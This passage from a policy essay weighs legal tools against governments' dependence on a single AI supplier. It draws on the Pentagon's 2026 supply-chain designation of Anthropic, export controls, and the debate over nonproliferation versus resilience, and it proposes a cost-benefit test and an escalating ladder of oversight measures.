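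An AI regulator would struggle with both demands. Nobody has a record of past cases from which to estimate the chance that dependence on an AI supplier leads to abuse. A legislature that wanted early reviews would have to state in the statute that a review needs no such estimate, and reserve the stricter test for measures that restrict someone.

The council had designated three companies besides MetLife. GE Capital sold more than half of its assets, and the council removed its designation in 2016, which is roughly what a structural trigger should achieve. Under the next administration, the council released the insurers AIG and Prudential, and the government dropped its appeal in the MetLife case. New guidance in 2019 made designating an individual company a last resort, and further guidance in 2023 removed most of the new hurdles. The council has not designated any company since MetLife.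 Congress never repealed the power, but the council needs the Treasury secretary's vote to use it, so its use depends on whether the secretary is willing.

The procedure made misuse difficult because it involved ten voting members, 17 months and a chance for the company to respond. It also took 32 months from the final stage of review to the court's ruling. If the invented country had begun such a process at the end of year 2, when it had 30,000 trained staff, the ruling would have come in August of year 5, when it had fewer than 4,000.

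### The supply-chain designation of Anthropic

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Defense Department in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The company's terms ruled out using its model, Claude, for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives the sequence of events from the court's opinion. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept "all lawful uses". It refused on 26 February. Five days later, on 3 March, Hegseth formally determined that using Claude posed a supply-chain risk, and on 6 March the department ordered its removal within 180 days.

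Hegseth had also announced that nobody doing business with the military could have commercial dealings with Anthropic, and President Trump had told all federal agencies to stop using its technology, according to Xinhua's *U.S. judge rules Pentagon blacklisting of Anthropic unlawful* (2026). The determination relied on two statutes, which Anthropic had to challenge in different courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin granted a preliminary injunction on 26 March. On 27 August she ruled for the company on all but one claim, finding that the government had retaliated against it with an "empty invocation of national security".

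On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, reached the opposite result under the other statute, a 2018 law on procurement security. The law covers the risk that someone will sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a system to deny or disrupt its use. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by a technology trade association whose members have an interest in the outcome, explains that the majority read these words as requiring no bad motive, so what mattered was Anthropic's conduct, whatever its reasons. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress meant deliberate subversion by deceptive means. Both rulings can stand because the statutes differ.

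Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, and that Hegseth skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The request still seemed to be pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would grant it, because that court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

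The government has a serious argument that an army that builds software into its operations needs to know the software will work, and that a supplier able to enforce limits on its use can withhold it at a bad moment. A regulator in the invented country would have the same worry about depending on a single provider. But the department could have stopped buying Claude without restricting its contractors. If the invented provider refused to let a minister use its software to find critics among benefit claimants, the minister could use a similar law to label the refusal a supply risk. A trigger that ignores motive can't distinguish a supplier's refusal to assist abuse from an attempt to exploit its customer's dependence.

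Moving quickly helped the government, because the 180 days ran out on 2 September, more than three weeks before the appeals court ruled. If the law had been enforced as Anthropic reads it, the company would have been heard before the order was issued, when an error was still easy to correct.

### Export controls in June 2026

The Commerce Department's order barring foreign nationals from Anthropic's most advanced technology was over in less than three weeks, and on 1 July the company restored the two models it had withdrawn. Judge Lin's injunction, which was fast for a federal court, had taken 23 days. A company facing such an order might not get even an emergency ruling before the dispute ends. The 2018 statute behind most export controls also exempts such decisions from the usual rules on notice and from ordinary court review, though a company can still bring a constitutional claim.

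The quick reversal limited the damage but makes the order hard to judge. The company may have fixed a real problem, or the order may have been a mistake. A law requiring officials to publish their reasons, with secret details removed, would at least let outsiders tell which.

Such an order also harms customers. In year 5, the invented provider's software decides 15.3 million cases a year on its own, so a 19-day withdrawal would delay about 800,000 of them. If the provider were American and the customers were in another country, a US official could cause this delay without consulting anyone there. The list of those who can switch off an institution's AI should therefore include governments with power over its supplier.

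The US government has used export controls to restrict software before. In the 1990s it limited exports of encryption software and criminally investigated a programmer who had released some. Court rulings and executive action eventually rolled back the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and commerce, as Narayanan and Kapoor recall in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*.

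### Safety controls that concentrate power

Narayanan and Kapoor use "nonproliferation" for policies that limit how many actors have powerful AI, such as licences, export controls and bans on open-weight models. They argue that because the techniques for building AI are widely known and training keeps getting cheaper, a government has to keep tightening these controls to make them work. In their view, the controls also reduce competition, so more products depend on the same few models and one flaw can affect all of them, as worms did when most of the world's computers ran Windows. Safety research suffers because only researchers inside the licensed companies can study the best models closely. Control also moves to developers and governments, further from the people who use the systems.

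They prefer resilience, which means preparing society to absorb harm and recover. This would include better defences for hospitals and power grids, early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and more competition among AI developers. They describe three marks of an "extraordinary" intervention: it acts on predicted harm, restricts people not directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses the normal process of government. The more of these marks an intervention has, the stronger its justification should be. They cite the designation of Anthropic as a worrying example of government control.

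A company's own precautions can also concentrate power. Project Glasswing is an Anthropic programme that gave selected organisations access to a model with strong cyber capabilities so that they could find and fix software flaws. *The coup that arrived early* accepts that the intentions appear genuine, but objects that a small coalition now controls access to capabilities that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar class as dangerous in their work on coups. Exclusive access creates that risk even if nobody involved intends harm.

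The journalist Derek Thompson replies that AI, unlike earlier technologies, can develop dangerous abilities its developers did not expect, and that this justifies extraordinary measures, including limits on what companies may sell. oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, grants that Narayanan and Kapoor may be right about jobs over the next decade but thinks AI might change human life more than any technology before it. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that spreading powerful models widely, which helps if AI is a normal technology, could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They recommend spreading them cautiously and being ready to change course.

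Nobody can settle that dispute in advance, but a legislature worried about entrenched power can avoid the worst of it by choosing disclosure over licensing. Publishing who supplies the government's AI doesn't reduce the number of suppliers, and Narayanan and Kapoor regard transparency as helpful whatever one's view of AI. But if parliament responded to a 90 percent market share by requiring every supplier to hold an expensive licence, the dominant provider could afford one and its smaller rivals might not.

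### False alarms and irreversible misses

A measure is worth taking if the loss it would avert, multiplied by the probability that the danger is real, exceeds its cost:

probability × loss averted > cost of the measure

Suppose the warning comes at the end of year 2. Another 28,000 trained staff will leave over the next three years, and replacing them at $50,000 each would cost $1.4 billion. A published review costs $200,000. A one-year freeze on further automation would mean keeping or replacing the 12,000 people who would otherwise leave during year 3, which would cost $300 million at $50,000 each for an average of half a year. Replacing the provider might cost $700 million.

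| Measure | Cost | Probability needed to justify it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Published review | $200,000 | 0.014 percent |
| Published review, if only one in ten leads to a repair | $200,000 | 0.14 percent |
| One-year freeze | $300 million | 21 percent |
| Replacing the provider | $700 million | 50 percent |

If one warning in six is real, the review is clearly worth its cost and replacing the provider is not. The freeze falls just short, but it would be worth its cost if the averted loss were $1.8 billion rather than $1.4 billion, and the retraining bill leaves out anything that might happen while the country cannot leave its supplier. The freeze also helps only if someone uses the year to fix the problem, since otherwise it just postpones the loss.

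False alarms can waste money, and they can also do harm by slowing governments' adoption of AI. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that governments that adopt AI too slowly may push basic functions out to private companies that are less accountable to the public. People who can't get tax advice from the state already ask chatbots for it.

A miss can do far more than $1.4 billion of harm. Kulveit and colleagues fear an "effectively irreversible" loss of human influence over society, and Hadshar argues that once advanced AI runs the economy, government and military, the goals built into it will mainly determine what happens. If such a loss is permanent, no finite sum seems too much to pay to avoid it, and the formula then justifies any measure, however improbable the loss. Narayanan and Kapoor rightly call such conclusions absurd.

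A more useful form of the argument is that people should accept some loss to keep the ability to change their minds. The freeze on automation preserves that ability, because parliament can lift it and resume automation a year later, while caseworkers who have retired rarely come back. A power to shut down companies on suspicion does not, because a head of government could use it to remove the one supplier that refuses improper orders, and that may be as hard to undo as the dependence the power was meant to prevent. In the Forethought estimates, most of the risk comes from routes involving heads of government, so a false alarm that strengthens one can itself be an irreversible mistake.

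### A ladder of consequences

These calculations support a ladder on which each step needs better evidence and more people's agreement than the one below it.

| Step | What starts it | Who decides | When it ends |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public bodies publish figures on automation, suppliers, vacancies and trained staff | Any use of AI to decide cases | Nobody, since the duty is automatic | Never |
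| Independent audit | The index passes 30, or a quarter of legislators ask | National auditor | Report due in six months |
| Vote on the audit | The auditor finds that manual work would take over two years to restore | Legislature, within 60 days | With the vote |
| Freeze on automation, minimum staffing | The vote | Legislature, with appeal to a court | After one year, unless renewed |
| Order restricting a supplier | The regulator sues and proves its case | Court | When the supplier's position no longer justifies it |

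In the invented country, the index passes 30 by the end of year 2. The auditor reports by the end of June in year 3, parliament votes by the end of August, and a freeze would start with about 22,000 trained staff in place. The government's majority might vote the freeze down. Ministers would then have rejected a published finding, which their opponents could use against them at the next election.

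The freeze is precautionary, which is the first of Narayanan and Kapoor's marks, but it restricts the ministries that caused the problem and goes through parliament. An order against the supplier would need a stronger justification, because the supplier did not leave the oversight posts empty or let the staff go. Before any such order, the supplier should get notice, written reasons and a hearing. If a real emergency made that impossible, the order could lapse after two weeks unless a judge extended it.

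Expiry dates are only useful if renewal takes some effort. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, a declared emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it. Presidents have renewed Jimmy Carter's 1979 emergency over Iran every year since. Congress can vote to end an emergency, but the president can veto the resolution, as Trump did in 2019 over the border with Mexico. The sunset clauses in O'Keefe's approval scheme would instead put the burden on those who want the permission to continue, because it ends unless Congress passes a new law.

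The same rule has a drawback on the ladder, because limits on the government lapse unless parliament renews them. A provider or minister who dislikes the limits can wait for a friendlier majority. If parliament let the freeze expire in year 4, the ministries could resume automating, but they would still have to publish how many people could do the work without the software.
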